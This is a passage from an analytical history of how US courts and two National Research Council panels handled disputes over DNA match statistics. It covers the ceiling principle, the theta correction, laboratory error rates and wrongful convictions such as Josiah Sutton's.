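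Castro later pleaded guilty, which some defenders of DNA testing took as evidence that the critics had exaggerated. Thompson answers that the defence experts had never claimed that the results cleared Castro, only that Lifecodes had not justified its conclusion. He is right that a careless test can produce a correct answer. The plea is evidence of Castro's guilt, but it doesn't show how often work of this quality would incriminate an innocent person.

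Other courts disagreed about whether to adopt the third question. A federal appeals court adopted it in *Two Bulls*, as did the supreme courts of Kansas and Alabama. Indiana's supreme court and the New York appeal court in *Wesley* left the jury to decide how much a laboratory's mistakes in a particular case weakened the evidence, so films that another court might exclude could be admitted and challenged in cross-examination.

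### Counting scientists

*Castro* was unusual because the experts ended up agreeing. When they did not, judges had to find some other way to measure acceptance.

In *People v. Axell*, the California case about Cellmark's bins, three prosecution experts testified that scientists generally accepted the company's statistics, and three defence experts testified that they did not. In 1991 the appeal court sided with the prosecution. Thompson points out that the court relied partly on Kidd's unpublished data, which supposedly showed very small differences between population subgroups. Laurence Mueller's reanalysis later showed large differences among American Indian groups, and Axell was part American Indian. The court also dismissed some of the defence's concerns as hypothetical, because the problems had not arisen in that case. Most defence experts had seen only one or two cases, so they could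 seldom say how often a problem occurred.

The disagreement in *United States v. Yee*, the federal case in Ohio, was harder to dismiss. The defence had obtained the data behind the FBI's published research. In one unpublished study, the FBI had profiled 225 of its trainee agents twice. Daniel Hartl and other defence experts found that many trainees' two profiles did not match under the FBI's own rule. The FBI replied that it had run the two sets of tests under different conditions, but conditions also differ when it tests crime stains, so the concern remained.

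The FBI could not produce the original records for the results it considered most important to its match window. Those results had shown that bands from vaginal swabs tended to measure slightly longer than bands from the same person's blood. In newer data that the FBI supplied, the swab bands tended to measure shorter than the blood bands.

The magistrate who heard the evidence accepted many of the criticisms. He wrote of the "remarkably poor quality of the FBI's work" and acknowledged that distinguished scientists took opposite views. He still concluded that the government's witnesses probably knew better what the field accepted, and the court admitted the evidence. Thompson explains that the court said it was applying Frye, but the law in that circuit was looser than Frye. The government only had to produce experts who testified to general acceptance and whom the judge found persuasive,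 however firmly the other side's experts disagreed.

The magistrate was also persuaded by the prosecution's argument that, whatever the faults in the match window, two different people were very unlikely to match on several probes. Thompson objects that it also matters how likely the result would be if both samples came from the same person. Suppose that two bands differ by between 4% and 5%. If 1 in 100 repeat tests on the same person shows such a difference, and 1 in 100 strangers would also differ from the stain by that much, the result is equally likely either way and doesn't help show whether the samples came from the same person.

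The issue arose in a North Carolina case, *State v. Bruno*. The FBI measured one of the defendant's bands at 11,948 base pairs and the corresponding band in the stain at 12,622. With margins of 2.5%, the range for the defendant's band ends at about 12,247 and the range for the stain's band begins at about 12,306. The FBI declared a match even though the ranges do not overlap. The other seven bands agreed much more closely, so the evidence still counted against Bruno, but a jury would have been given the same statistic if every band had agreed perfectly.

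Some lawyers tried to measure acceptance more systematically. In July 1991 Charles Taylor, a population geneticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, identified 30 academics in his field who had taken a position on the laboratories' statistics. He counted 11 in favour and 19 against, and critics made up an even larger share of the scientists whose work the major textbooks cited. The defence introduced the survey in *People v. Halik*, a Los Angeles case. The judge also reviewed the records of several earlier hearings, found that most of the scientists who had spoken publicly about the FBI's matching procedure considered it unreliable, and excluded the DNA evidence.

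In *United States v. Porter*, which the District of Columbia's highest court decided in 1992, the government counted 45 scientists who had written articles or letters supporting its statistics and only 12 who had written against them. The court called these numbers "rather unimpressive" and refused to decide which group of distinguished scientists was more persuasive. The judges reasoned that if they had to choose between the groups, there was no general acceptance.

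The laboratories had the support of 37% of the scientists in one count and 79% in the other. The counts are not directly comparable because Taylor included only academic population geneticists, while the government counted authors, and one article with many authors can add a lot of names. We learn little from either count about scientists who had not taken a side. A judge who relied on either number would have left the decision to whoever drew up the list.

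The court in *Porter* avoided this problem by asking only whether a serious dispute existed. This question is easier to answer and more faithful to *Frye*. But it lets a sizeable minority of scientists keep evidence out, and the judge still has to decide how many opponents, and of what standing, make a dispute serious.

The objections had hardly changed. In *People v. Barney* (1992), another California appeal court excluded DNA statistics that Mueller had challenged in 1989 when testifying for two defendants. The court said his points were essentially those that Richard Lewontin and Hartl had since made in *Science*. Thompson concludes that judges changed their minds only because the critics had become more numerous and more eminent. That may be a slight overstatement, since the critics had also obtained more of the FBI's data by then. But he is right that a defendant convicted in 1989 could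 have raised much the same objection that led a court to exclude DNA evidence in 1992.

### Who belongs to the field

A lawyer with too few scientists on their side could argue that some of the opposing scientists should not be counted. Several of the defence's population geneticists did their experiments on fruit flies, which breed quickly enough for scientists to follow genes through many generations. Prosecutors argued that these geneticists were not qualified to comment on human DNA profiles. In two California cases in 1991, *People v. Gross* and *People v. Martinez*, Judge Theodore Millard agreed and ruled that fruit-fly experts in evolutionary biology fell outside the relevant scientific community.

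Most scientists, including some on the prosecution's side, rejected this distinction. Bruce Weir, perhaps the prosecution's most distinguished witness, testified that the methods for detecting population structure are the same in flies and humans. Lander thought fruit-fly geneticists might even be better qualified to discuss the theory. Experience with human populations matters for some questions, such as how often Americans marry within their ethnic group. But the disputed calculation relied on general theory, so Millard's rule excluded people who understood that theory well.

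Courts also narrowed the field to scientists familiar with the latest data. Testifying in *Halik*, Weir said that knowledgeable scientists universally accepted the FBI's statistical method. On cross-examination, he acknowledged the expertise of Lewontin, Hartl, Lander and Mueller, but discounted their opinions because they had not seen an important set of data. These data were unpublished and only Weir had analysed them, so, as Thompson remarks, universal acceptance meant acceptance by one person.

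Judges need to understand a fair amount of the science to apply the Frye test, although the test was supposed to spare them from this. Without that understanding, they cannot tell whether fruit-fly research is relevant or whether an unpublished dataset answers an objection. The judges in *Barney* admitted that they had "struggled to grasp these concepts" and thought it unreasonable to expect jurors to do better.

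### Pressure on the critics

California's supreme court had said in 1982 that a judge may safely conclude that a technique lacks the consensus required by the Frye test if scientists "significant either in number or expertise" publicly oppose it. This gives prosecutors a reason to want critics to stay silent. Thompson argues that it can also discourage polite debate. A prosecution expert who treats an opponent as a serious scientist with a mistaken view comes close to admitting that a scientific dispute exists, so it is safer to call the opponent ignorant or dishonest.

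He describes three episodes, drawing mainly on reports in *Science*, *Nature* and *The New York Times*.

The first concerned Lewontin and Hartl's article, which *Science* had already accepted when a federal prosecutor telephoned Hartl twice. Hartl said the prosecutor pressed him to withdraw it and warned of the consequences for future prosecutions. Hartl called the conversations "chilling". When he refused, Thomas Caskey, a geneticist who often testified for the prosecution, persuaded the journal's editor to reconsider the article. It appeared after Hartl and Lewontin agreed to soften it. On Caskey's recommendation, the editor also commissioned the reply by Ranajit Chakraborty and Kidd that ran in the same issue. Caskey told *Nature* he worried that courts might reopen cases, and perhaps overturn convictions, if a scientific journal published what he regarded as defence testimony.

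In the second, a California prosecutor wrote a series of letters about Mueller to editors who were considering his articles, to his head of department and to the chancellor of his university. The prosecutor called Mueller's ideas "knuckle-headed" and suggested that he was unethical.

The third involved Seymour Geisser, a statistician who testified for the defence in Minneapolis. He had submitted an article to the journal *Genetics*, and a prosecutor faxed him a request to bring its reviews to court. Geisser did not receive the reviews until fifteen minutes later. They were negative and led to the article's rejection. Chakraborty, who often testified against Geisser and shared a $200,000 Justice Department grant for research to validate DNA tests, wrote the most negative one. He had not told the editor of any possible conflict of interest.

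Some of these episodes are worse than others. The account of the telephone calls is Hartl's, and an editor may reasonably invite a reply to a controversial article. Chakraborty's criticisms of Geisser's article may have been correct, but he should have disclosed his interest, and a prosecutor should not have known about confidential reviews before the author did. The letters to Mueller's employer were the most clearly improper, because a university chancellor has no role in deciding whether a statistical argument is sound.

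The pressure also made the scientific literature a worse guide for judges. In *Porter*, the government measured scientific opinion by counting articles and letters, while people with a stake in such cases were trying to influence what journals published.

### The charge of hired dissent

Prosecutors and forensic scientists, by contrast, said that a small group of scientists was earning large fees by exaggerating the faults of an excellent technique. George Clarke, a California prosecutor, called this "counterfeit dissent". The defence experts came from universities and had no previous experience of forensic testing, and most learned the details only after a defence lawyer hired them.

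The Frye test makes this complaint plausible too. If a serious dispute is enough to keep evidence out, any credible scientist's objection helps the defendant, even if it doesn't show that the laboratory's figure is wrong by enough to matter. A prosecutor facing such a witness might sincerely believe that the court was about to lose good evidence against a rapist over a technicality.

However, people on both sides received money. Baird and Giusti were Lifecodes employees when they testified in *Andrews*, and Chakraborty had his grant. The law professor Andre Moenssens, who wrote in defence of DNA testing, had represented Lifecodes as a friend of the court in *Andrews*. Thompson is not neutral either. He thanks Mueller and Scheck for their comments on his article, and he often wrote with Simon Ford, the defence expert in the *Despain* case.

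The criticisms of laboratory work held up well. In *Castro*, the prosecution's own witnesses stopped supporting the claimed match. Lifecodes stopped using bins that were too narrow, and nobody could seriously claim that false positives were impossible.

Some criticisms about population structure overstated the error it caused. Weir's comparisons of databases suggested that the error was usually small, and Lewontin and Hartl weakened their own claim in 1993. By 1996, appeal courts in New Jersey and Washington had held that scientists generally accepted the product rule, and Giannelli reported that DNA evidence of some kind was admissible in every state.

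The critics still had good reason to object, because when they first did so, the laboratories had not done the research needed to show how large the error was. A defence expert who said in 1989 that nobody knew its size was closer to the truth than a prosecution expert who said there was nothing to worry about.

### Would *Daubert* have helped?

After *Daubert*, a dispute among scientists was no longer enough to keep evidence out of federal court. A prosecutor could concede that respectable scientists objected and argue that they were mistaken, so there was less reason to drive critics out of the debate.

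Publication and general acceptance are both *Daubert* factors, so a party still gains if a journal rejects or delays an opponent's article. The error rate is also a factor, which gives a laboratory a reason to define errors in a way that excludes its own mistakes, as the witnesses who called false positives impossible had done. Because the judge now has to decide whose science is better, a lawyer has as much reason as before to attack an expert's reputation.

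The earlier cases suggest how a flexible test can go wrong. The Florida court in *Andrews* used a test much like *Daubert*'s and heard only from the prosecution's witnesses. The court in *Yee* heard from both sides at length, under a rule that let it side with the experts it found more persuasive. It accepted that much of the FBI's work was poor and admitted the results anyway. A flexible test lets a judge directly examine the quality of the research, but it also lets the judge find serious faults and still admit the evidence.

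There is little direct evidence of how *Daubert* affected the treatment of critics. The calls to Hartl, the letters about Mueller and the review of Geisser's article all came before the decision, and only sixteen months after it, Lander and Bruce Budowle declared that the dispute was over. The federal appeals courts mostly admitted the statistics. In *United States v. Chischilly* (1994), for example, one court accepted an estimate from the FBI's Native American database, although the defendant was Navajo and the database may have included too few Navajo people.

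## What the scientific panels settled and what they left open

By the summer of 1989, scientists and lawyers were calling on the National Academy of Sciences to examine DNA evidence. The academy's research arm, which assembles experts to advise the government, appointed two panels, which reported in 1992 and 1996. Neither had authority over courts or laboratories, so a recommendation took effect only if a judge relied on it, a laboratory adopted it or Congress made it law.

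### The first panel

The panel that wrote the National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992) first met in January 1990. Six organizations paid for the study, including the FBI, whose tests were in dispute. Victor McKusick, a medical geneticist at Johns Hopkins, chaired the panel. The eleven others who signed the report included two state forensic scientists, a federal judge, the law professor Richard Lempert and Eric Lander, who had testified for the defence in *Castro*.

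Two members resigned during the panel's work. Michael Hunkapiller, who left in August 1990, worked for Applied Biosystems, a company that sold instruments for analysing DNA. Thomas Caskey left in December 1991, the same month *Science* printed the reply to Lewontin and Hartl that he had recommended. Thompson mentions charges that the panel was biased and open to improper influence. Both sides had some reason for suspicion, since Caskey often testified for the prosecution and Lander had led the attack on Lifecodes. But the panel criticised the FBI despite receiving money from it. According to BioWorld (1994), the panel wrote that the FBI lacked expertise in some of the necessary quality control and "may be perceived as an advocate" for the technology.

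The panel endorsed DNA typing and wanted courts to keep using it while laboratories improved. *The New York Times* misreported this on April 14, 1992, and corrected itself the next day. The panel still added to its report a statement that no general moratorium was needed.

### The ceiling principle

The panel noted that in one Manhattan murder investigation, estimates of how common the profile was ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 739 billion. The first figure came from counting matches in a database, and the second from multiplying the lowest plausible frequencies of each allele.

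The panel did not decide which geneticists were right about population structure. It had some evidence that the product rule worked well, because in 7.6 million comparisons between pairs of people in the FBI's database, no pair matched at five loci and only one matched at three. It still chose to assume "for the sake of discussion" that structure might exist. It reasoned that caution is appropriate in a criminal trial, and that a cautious figure does little harm to the prosecution's case because the laboratory can usually test more loci. Laboratories would also soon be using loci that nobody had studied, and the panel wanted a calculation that did not depend on the suspect's ethnic group.

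Its solution, the ceiling principle, still multiplies allele frequencies, but for each allele the analyst uses a frequency at least as high as the allele has in any subgroup. If the alleles are independent within each subgroup, the product is at least as high as the frequency of the profile in every subgroup, and therefore in any mixture of them. The analyst doesn't need to know how large the subgroups are or which one the suspect belongs to.

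To find these maximum frequencies, the panel proposed taking blood from 100 people in each of 15 to 20 fairly uniform populations, such as Germans, Navajo, Puerto Ricans and West Africans. Samples this small could work because comparing groups directly requires far fewer people than looking for signs of structure in a mixed database. In an extreme example the panel gave, the usual test on a mixed population would need almost 1,200 people to detect a difference that a direct comparison could find with 22.

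The analyst would then use the highest frequency found in any of these populations, or 5% if that was higher. The 5% minimum was meant to protect people who belonged to groups that nobody had sampled. An allele with a frequency of 1% in several populations may by chance have become five times as common in another, especially a small one.

Since nobody had yet collected the samples, the panel also proposed an interim version. The analyst uses existing databases to calculate the upper 95% confidence limit for the allele's frequency in each of at least three major racial groups, then takes the highest limit or 10%, whichever is larger.

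In the worked example, the suspect matches at four loci, with one allele at 3% and one at 5% in each. In a database of 500 alleles, the panel's formula gives upper limits of about 4.5% and 6.9%. If the limits in the other databases are also below 10%, the analyst uses 10% for every allele. The frequency at each locus is then

2 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.02,

and over four loci it is 0.02⁴ = 0.00000016, or 1 in 6.25 million. The product rule gave 1 in 12 billion, so the interim ceiling makes the profile look about 2,000 times as common. With the permanent minimum of 5%, the result would be 0.005⁴, or 1 in 1.6 billion.

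The interim ceiling would have worked well in the earlier made-up example, where each of the suspect's alleles had a frequency of 10% in the hidden subgroup. It gives 1 in 6.25 million, which is exactly the profile's frequency in that subgroup.

### Why geneticists attacked it

Many statisticians and population geneticists disliked the ceiling principle. James Crow, who chaired the second National Research Council panel, summarized their complaints in his preface to its report. Critics said the method was arbitrary, unnecessarily cautious, and open to misuse, and that it ignored population genetics.

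The minimums were the most obviously arbitrary part. The panel said it based the 5% figure on genetic theory and computation, but it did not print the calculation. Raising the minimum from 5% to 10% for all eight alleles in the worked example changes the answer by a factor of 2⁸, or 256.

The method also produces a figure that does not describe any actual population, because it may take the highest frequency of one allele from one group and the highest frequency of the next allele from another. In the panel's example, which used two loci and three imaginary populations, the method gave about 1 in 3,000, while applying the product rule to each population separately gave at most 1 in 8,100. The panel considered this difference an advantage, because a person of mixed ancestry can inherit alleles that are common in different groups.

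Devlin et al. (1994), in *Comments on the Statistical Aspects of the NRC's Report on DNA Typing*, also disputed the design of the proposed population study and the panel's view of how to interpret the evidence in court. Joel Cohen, who had written with Lander about the statistics the year before, made the opposite complaint, that the ceiling was not always cautious enough. It can fail if an allele is more common in an unsampled group than the ceiling allows, or if alleles are correlated even within a subgroup. His argument is mathematically correct, but the minimums leave a lot of room for such errors.

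In practice, prosecutors and defendants calculated very different ceilings for the same profile. Some experts searched data on many small groups for the highest frequency of each allele, took the upper confidence limit of that frequency, and also used very wide bins. The second panel said that the first had never intended this. In 1994, forensic scientists including the FBI's Bruce Budowle published a common procedure. *The Technical Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (TWGDAM) consensus approach* (Ban, Barna and colleagues, 1994) described it as a way to derive conservative estimates.

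The ceiling principle was partly science and partly policy. It involved the scientific question of how much allele frequencies differ between Navajo and Sioux, and the policy question of how far a court should lean towards the defendant while nobody knows the answer. Population geneticists have no special authority over the policy question. Kaye (1995), in *The forensic debut of the NRC's DNA report*, urged judges to separate the two and to defer less to the panel on policy.

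Paul Ferrara, a panel member who ran Virginia's forensic laboratories, told The Harvard Crimson (1994) that the "ceiling compromise" limited multiplication "so the numbers aren't so big". *After the DNA Wars* (1997), by Richard Lempert, another member, explains why the compromise was useful under the Frye test. Scientists who disagreed about the true frequency could still agree that it was no higher than the ceiling, so the prosecution could offer a generally accepted upper limit without winning the argument over population structure.

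The panel's compromise seems a sensible way to use evidence while scientists are still working on a problem. But the panel presented it as a scientific recommendation, so critics challenged it on scientific grounds, and judges had another controversy to consider.

### What the courts made of the 1992 report

The panel's report endorsed DNA typing and was written partly to help courts use it, but it also said that "substantial controversy" existed over how to estimate the frequency of a profile. Many judges took this as proof that scientists disagreed, which was enough to exclude the estimates under the Frye test. In 1992, after the report appeared, three appeal courts excluded DNA statistics: the California court in *People v. Barney*, the Massachusetts supreme court in *Commonwealth v. Lanigan* and the New Hampshire supreme court in *State v. Vandebogart*.

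The same report gave these courts a way to admit the evidence, the ceiling method. The New Hampshire court sent its case back for the trial judge to decide whether scientists generally accepted the method, and in 1994 it upheld a finding that they did. Massachusetts's highest court also accepted a ceiling calculation that year, when it heard *Lanigan* again.

According to the later National Research Council review of the cases, a few judges took the attacks on the ceiling principle as a reason to exclude DNA evidence altogether, although most of the attackers thought the ceiling was too generous to defendants and would have been happy for the jury to hear a much smaller match probability. Other courts recognized that this was the attackers' view. In *People v. Wallace* (1993), however, a California appeal court reasoned that it hardly mattered that scientific opinion was moving towards the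 product rule while respected scientists still opposed it.

Judges could also turn small technical recommendations into legal requirements. The first panel recommended that laboratories using fixed bins add up every bin within the match window. When *United States v. Porter* returned to the trial court in 1994, the judge held that this was the only generally accepted way to use fixed bins. Two years later, the second panel decided that taking the fuller of the two bins was more accurate.

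### Lander and Budowle declare the dispute over

In October 1994, Lander and Budowle published a commentary in *Nature* titled "DNA fingerprinting dispute laid to rest". Budowle had helped design the FBI's DNA programme, and Lander had been one of its best-known critics. O.J. Simpson's murder trial was about to bring DNA evidence to an enormous audience, and news magazines were still calling the technique controversial.

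As BioWorld reported, they counted more than 400 scientific papers, 100 conferences and 150 court decisions. Those totals show how much work had been done on the subject, but not that the people doing it agreed. Their better argument was that the interim ceiling could still give 1 in 6.25 million for four loci, the same figure as in the worked example, and that two more loci could take it beyond 1 in 15 billion. They wrote that if other evidence had already led the police to a suspect, the jury only needed to know that the profile was very rare, whether the figure was 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million.

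That last claim is plausible for such a suspect, though a skeptical juror might reasonably care about the difference between the first figure and the last. It does not hold for a suspect found by searching a database, and Lander and Budowle did not claim otherwise. If the police compare a stain with a million profiles, a profile with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 will produce about 100 matches by chance.

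They also tried to undo the harm done by the 1992 report, which, they wrote, had failed to make clear that the ceiling was an extremely cautious figure and that experts could also give their own best estimate from the product rule. But the report had said that the ceiling principle "should be used", and it set out exactly what laboratories should present in the meantime, which did not include an ordinary product-rule figure. Judges reasonably read this as a rejection of the usual calculation.

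Lempert, who had sat on the panel with Lander, replied that Lander and Budowle had declared a "private truce" and suggested that it included everyone. He wrote that some veterans of the dispute were not ready to stop. Richard Lewontin objected to the second panel's membership and its handling of laboratory error. By then, much of the remaining disagreement was about laboratory mistakes, and Lander and Budowle's argument about rarity has no bearing on those.

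### The second panel

William Sessions, the director of the FBI, asked for a new study in April 1993. Uncertainty over funding delayed it for a year, and the committee first met in September 1994. Its members had agreed on their main recommendations by the following summer, but the report did not appear until 1996. The Justice Department's research institute again helped fund the study, but the FBI did not.

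The new panel had narrower instructions, which were to concentrate on statistics and population genetics and to correct statements in the first report that people had "seriously misinterpreted". Its instructions did not cover the cost and availability of experts, which the first panel had discussed.

The second panel also had more specialists in the disputed subjects than the first. The National Academies Press' *Biographical Information* lists two theoretical population geneticists and two statisticians among its members. Crow, the chairman, had spent his career on population genetics and fruit flies, so Judge Millard's rule in *Gross* and *Martinez* might have barred him from testifying. Two members had served on the first panel, and McKusick stayed on as an adviser. Another member, David Kaye, had published a critique of the first report in 1993. The second panel therefore included people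 already involved in the dispute, but it had fewer ties to particular cases than the first, which had included Lander and, for a while, Caskey.

By then, researchers had much more data on allele frequencies in many ethnic and regional groups, although they hadn't collected it in quite the way the first panel had wanted. The National Research Council panel concluded that this data had largely filled the gap that worried its predecessor. Differences between subgroups were real but seldom changed a profile's frequency very much. The panel considered a product-rule estimate from a good database accurate to within about a factor of ten in either direction. For the worked example, this means between 1 in 1.2 billion and 1 in 120 billion.

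The panel therefore recommended the ordinary product rule for most cases. It described the ceiling as one way to get a very high upper limit, but saw no convincing scientific reason to insist on it.

### The theta correction

The product rule can still give badly wrong results when the suspect and the other possible culprits belong to the same subgroup, as in *Two Bulls*. If a laboratory has data on that subgroup, it should use them. For cases where it has data only on the wider population, the National Research Council panel recommended a correction based on a number called theta (θ).

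Theta measures how much allele frequencies differ between subgroups. It is roughly the chance that two alleles drawn from the same subgroup are both copies of one allele in a shared ancestor. The panel suggested 0.01 as a cautious value for the general American population and 0.03 for some small, isolated groups.

Suppose that the suspect has alleles A and B, whose frequencies in the wider population are p and q. If he is innocent, the culprit is someone else from his subgroup. The suspect's own profile is a tiny sample of that subgroup, and because it contains an A, A is probably a little more common there than in the wider population. The chance that the culprit's first allele is A is therefore not p but

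[θ + (1 − θ)p] / (1 + θ).

The chance that his second allele is B goes up for the same reason, to

[θ + (1 − θ)q] / (1 + 2θ).

The denominator is slightly different because there are now three known alleles instead of two. The culprit could also have inherited the alleles the other way round, so the frequency for a person with two different alleles is

2[θ + (1 − θ)p][θ + (1 − θ)q] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)].

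If the suspect has two copies of A, he provides stronger evidence that A is common in his subgroup. The formula is then

[2θ + (1 − θ)p][3θ + (1 − θ)p] / [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)].

When theta is zero, these formulas reduce to 2pq and p². The correction is larger for a person with two copies of one allele. For an allele with a frequency of 5%, p² is 0.0025, but the formula gives 0.0054 if theta is 0.01 and 0.0138 if it is 0.03.

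In the worked example, all four loci have two different alleles. With theta at 0.01, the frequency at each locus goes from 0.003 to about 0.0046. With theta at 0.03, it is about 0.0085. The various methods give these results for the same four-locus profile:

| Calculation | Frequency of the profile |
|---|---|
| Product rule | 1 in 12 billion |
| Theta correction, θ = 0.01 | 1 in 2.3 billion |
| Ceiling principle, 5% minimum | 1 in 1.6 billion |
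| Theta correction, θ = 0.03 | 1 in 190 million |
| Interim ceiling, 10% minimum | 1 in 6.25 million |

Theta's advantage over the ceiling is that researchers can measure it. An expert who thinks 0.01 is too low for a particular group can collect data and show this, whereas nobody could test whether 10% was the right minimum.

But the correction's accuracy depends on the value chosen for theta. In the made-up example with the hidden subgroup, setting theta at 0.03 gives about 1 in 48 million. The profile would still be almost eight times as common in the subgroup as the laboratory reported, because the subgroup differs from everyone else more than that value allows for. The data collected by 1996 suggested that differences this large were unusual in the United States, but did not rule them out for every small community.

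### From evidence of controversy to evidence of agreement

The second report was much better received. Lempert notes that Bruce Weir, who had criticized the first report in print, congratulated the second panel, and that a California prosecutor called its guidelines reasonable.

Courts had begun to change their minds before the 1996 report appeared. In *Lindsey v. People* (1995), the Colorado supreme court thought that the debate had returned to where it began. In *People v. Soto* (1999), California's supreme court held that scientists now generally accepted the ordinary product rule, citing the 1996 report. Seven years earlier, in *Barney*, a California court had treated the scientific literature as proof that scientists did not generally accept the rule.

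Both rulings applied the Frye test reasonably. Researchers had collected the missing data in the meantime, and most of the critics' specific predictions of large errors had proved wrong for the main American populations. The panels helped by giving judges something better to rely on than a count of witnesses. But the 1992 report shows that an expert panel can also prolong a legal dispute if it describes the disagreement more clearly than its own solution.

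### What a random match probability leaves out

Both panels pointed out that a random match probability does not apply to relatives. Two brothers have a 25% chance of inheriting the same pair of alleles at any locus, and they may also match because they share one allele and happen to have the same second one. In the worked example, a brother of the suspect would match at one locus with a probability of about 27%, and at all four with a probability of about 1 in 190. If a brother could have committed the crime, the relevant probability for him is 1 in 190, not 1 in 12 billion. The police can often test the brother.

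The figure also leaves out mistakes. Suppose that the chance of a coincidental match is 1 in a billion, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 out of every 100 comparisons between samples from different people. The chance that the test will implicate an innocent man is then

0.01 + 0.000000001 = 0.010000001,

or about 1 in 100. Testing more loci could reduce the chance of coincidence to 1 in a trillion, and the total would still be about 1 in 100.

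Suppose that 1,000 men could have left a stain and the laboratory tests them all. If 1 in 100 men have the DNA profile found in the stain, the man who left it will match, but so will about ten of the others, so any one of the matching men has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being the source. If only one in a billion men have the profile, and false matches could arise only by coincidence, the chance of any false match is about one in a million.

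A good laboratory's error rate may be below 1%, but even if errors produced a false match only once in 10,000 comparisons, a false match would still be 100,000 times as likely as a coincidental match with a probability of 1 in a billion. By 1996, geneticists had spent several years arguing over whether a match probability should be 1 in 12 billion or 1 in 6 million, though both were probably far smaller than the risk of a mix-up.

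### How the panels advised courts on error

The best early data on laboratory errors came from tests that California's crime laboratory directors organized in the late 1980s. According to the 1992 National Research Council panel, one commercial laboratory reported one false match among 50 samples in each of the first two rounds. It had loaded a sample wrongly in the first round and contaminated its chemicals in the second. Another laboratory made one error in the first round and none later. A third had no false matches in the tests but reportedly mixed up samples in real cases.

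Even these results do not give a simple error rate. Fifty samples form 1,225 pairs, so one false match could mean an error rate of 1 in 50 or a much lower one, depending on whether one counts samples or pairs.

The first panel thought juries should hear about errors anyway. It wanted outsiders to test laboratories continually with samples that the analysts could not distinguish from ordinary casework. For example, jurors who heard that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in a million should also hear that the laboratory had got 1 test in 500 wrong. The panel did not want experts to combine the two figures, because coincidence and error are different.

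The second panel backed away from this advice. It agreed that laboratories should take regular tests, but thought it "exceedingly difficult" to estimate the relevant error rate from the results. A laboratory that finds the cause of a mistake is unlikely to repeat it, so its past errors may be a poor guide to the chance of error in the current case. The panel recommended better procedures and, where possible, a second test by an independent laboratory. It said that whether juries should hear the test results was a question of policy, which it did not answer.

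A second test does give the jury evidence about the sample in this case, which an average error rate cannot. But the difficulty of measuring an error rate is a poor reason to leave it out. Lempert uses an example from the panel's own report, in which two laboratories each have a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 and each take 1,000 tests. By chance, one makes no mistakes and the other makes one, so the upper 95% limits for their error rates are 0.30% and 0.47%. The panel worried that these estimates differ from each other and from the truth. Lempert answers that either is a far better guide to the value of a reported match than a random match probability of one in many millions.

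The first panel used a deliberately high estimate to protect the defendant when nobody knew how much population structure mattered. The same approach would work for laboratory error. If the second panel's advice leads a court to omit the error rate, the jury hears a calculation in which that rate is effectively zero.

The first panel's advice has a weakness too. Jonathan Koehler and colleagues found in 1995 that mock jurors who heard the two figures separately tended not to combine them properly, and were still impressed by the tiny chance of coincidence. Lempert would like the experiment repeated with a realistic trial and jurors who deliberate, since Koehler's materials were very simple.

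Most courts followed neither panel closely. They treated the possibility of error as a question of weight and left it to cross-examination. But the judge who reheard *Porter* in 1994 required the prosecution to present the laboratory's test record along with the match statistic.

The first panel also didn't get the independent oversight it wanted. It had proposed a national committee on forensic DNA typing under an agency such as the National Institutes of Health, but no agency took this on. In 1994, Congress instead created an advisory board to set standards. It had the FBI appoint the board's members from nominations by the National Academy of Sciences and other bodies, even though the panel had thought people might see the FBI as an advocate. The board still had influence, because laboratories had to meet its standards to receive certain federal funds.

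### Houston and other false matches

In *Forensic DNA Evidence*, published twenty years after the first report, Thompson (2012) could find no measurements of the error rate in DNA casework since the late 1980s. Analysts in accredited laboratories took two proficiency tests a year, but they generally knew they were being tested, and many laboratories kept the results confidential. Most of what outsiders knew about errors came from individual cases, which show how mistakes happen but not how often.

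In Las Vegas, the police laboratory switched samples from two men it had tested after a 2001 robbery, and the wrong man spent nearly four years in prison. The mistake was discovered only because the other man was later convicted of a different crime in California, and his profile in a database matched the evidence from the robbery. In Philadelphia, a laboratory reported in 2000 that Joseph McNeil's DNA was in three samples from a rape victim. It had confused his reference sample with hers, so the DNA it identified as his was her own. This one mistake produced all three matches, but McNeil's lawyer could not believe that all three might be wrong.

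The failure in Houston was larger. A jury there took two hours to convict Josiah Sutton of a 1998 rape after prosecutors presented a DNA match with odds of 1 in 694,000, and he received a 25-year sentence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Test Applied to DNA Isn't Always A-OK*, Thompson reviewed the evidence and found that Sutton's DNA was not in any of the police samples. Further testing cleared Sutton, and he left prison in March 2003. Thompson's wider review of the laboratory's work had already helped close it, and prosecutors had to reconsider about ten years of convictions that relied on its DNA results.

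Neither the ceiling principle nor the theta correction would have helped Sutton. They would have replaced 1 in 694,000 with a less impressive figure, but the laboratory had misread the evidence, and how common his profile was did not matter if it was not in the evidence. Other recommendations from 1992 might have helped. The first panel had said courts should require a laboratory to be accredited for each DNA method it used, and the Houston laboratory had no accreditation.

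The case also gives some support to the second panel, because a new test exonerated Sutton. Thompson counts three men in the United States, including Sutton, who were imprisoned because of erroneous DNA matches and later cleared by DNA tests. But a new test cannot reveal every error. If the evidence was contaminated or mislabelled before it was divided, the second laboratory will get the same wrong answer as the first. Sometimes the first test also uses up the whole sample, leaving nothing to retest.

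## What defendants could afford, obtain and test

To find a mistake like the one in Sutton's case, someone who knows what to look for has to go through the laboratory's records. The defence therefore needs an expert, money to pay the expert, the records and time to study them before the hearing. Prosecutors could usually turn to the laboratories for witnesses and advice. The commercial laboratories also hired private lawyers, and the FBI sent its own, to help prosecutors fight requests for data. According to Thompson, defence lawyers often recruited scientists at the last minute and put them on the stand after hardly any preparation.

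### Precedents from one-sided hearings

When a defendant loses because he has no expert, his loss can also make things harder for later defendants. If an appeal court rules that scientists generally accept a technique, the trial judges below it normally follow the ruling, and courts in other states may cite it. These later courts don't always mention how little opposition the first court heard.

Minnesota's highest court first considered DNA evidence in *State v. Schwartz*, in November 1989. The judges cited decisions from Florida, Maryland, New York and Virginia to support the view that DNA typing was reliable or generally accepted. In the Florida case, *Andrews*, the defence called no expert. In *Wesley*, one of the New York cases, the judge dismissed the testimony of the hospital blood specialist who appeared for the defence. In the Virginia case, *Spencer v. Commonwealth*, nobody contradicted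 the prosecution's experts on the technique, although there was little other evidence against the defendant. The Minnesota judges also cited *Castro*, in which the defence had examined the laboratory's work thoroughly. A judge who simply counted the decisions would have given *Andrews* as much weight as *Castro*.

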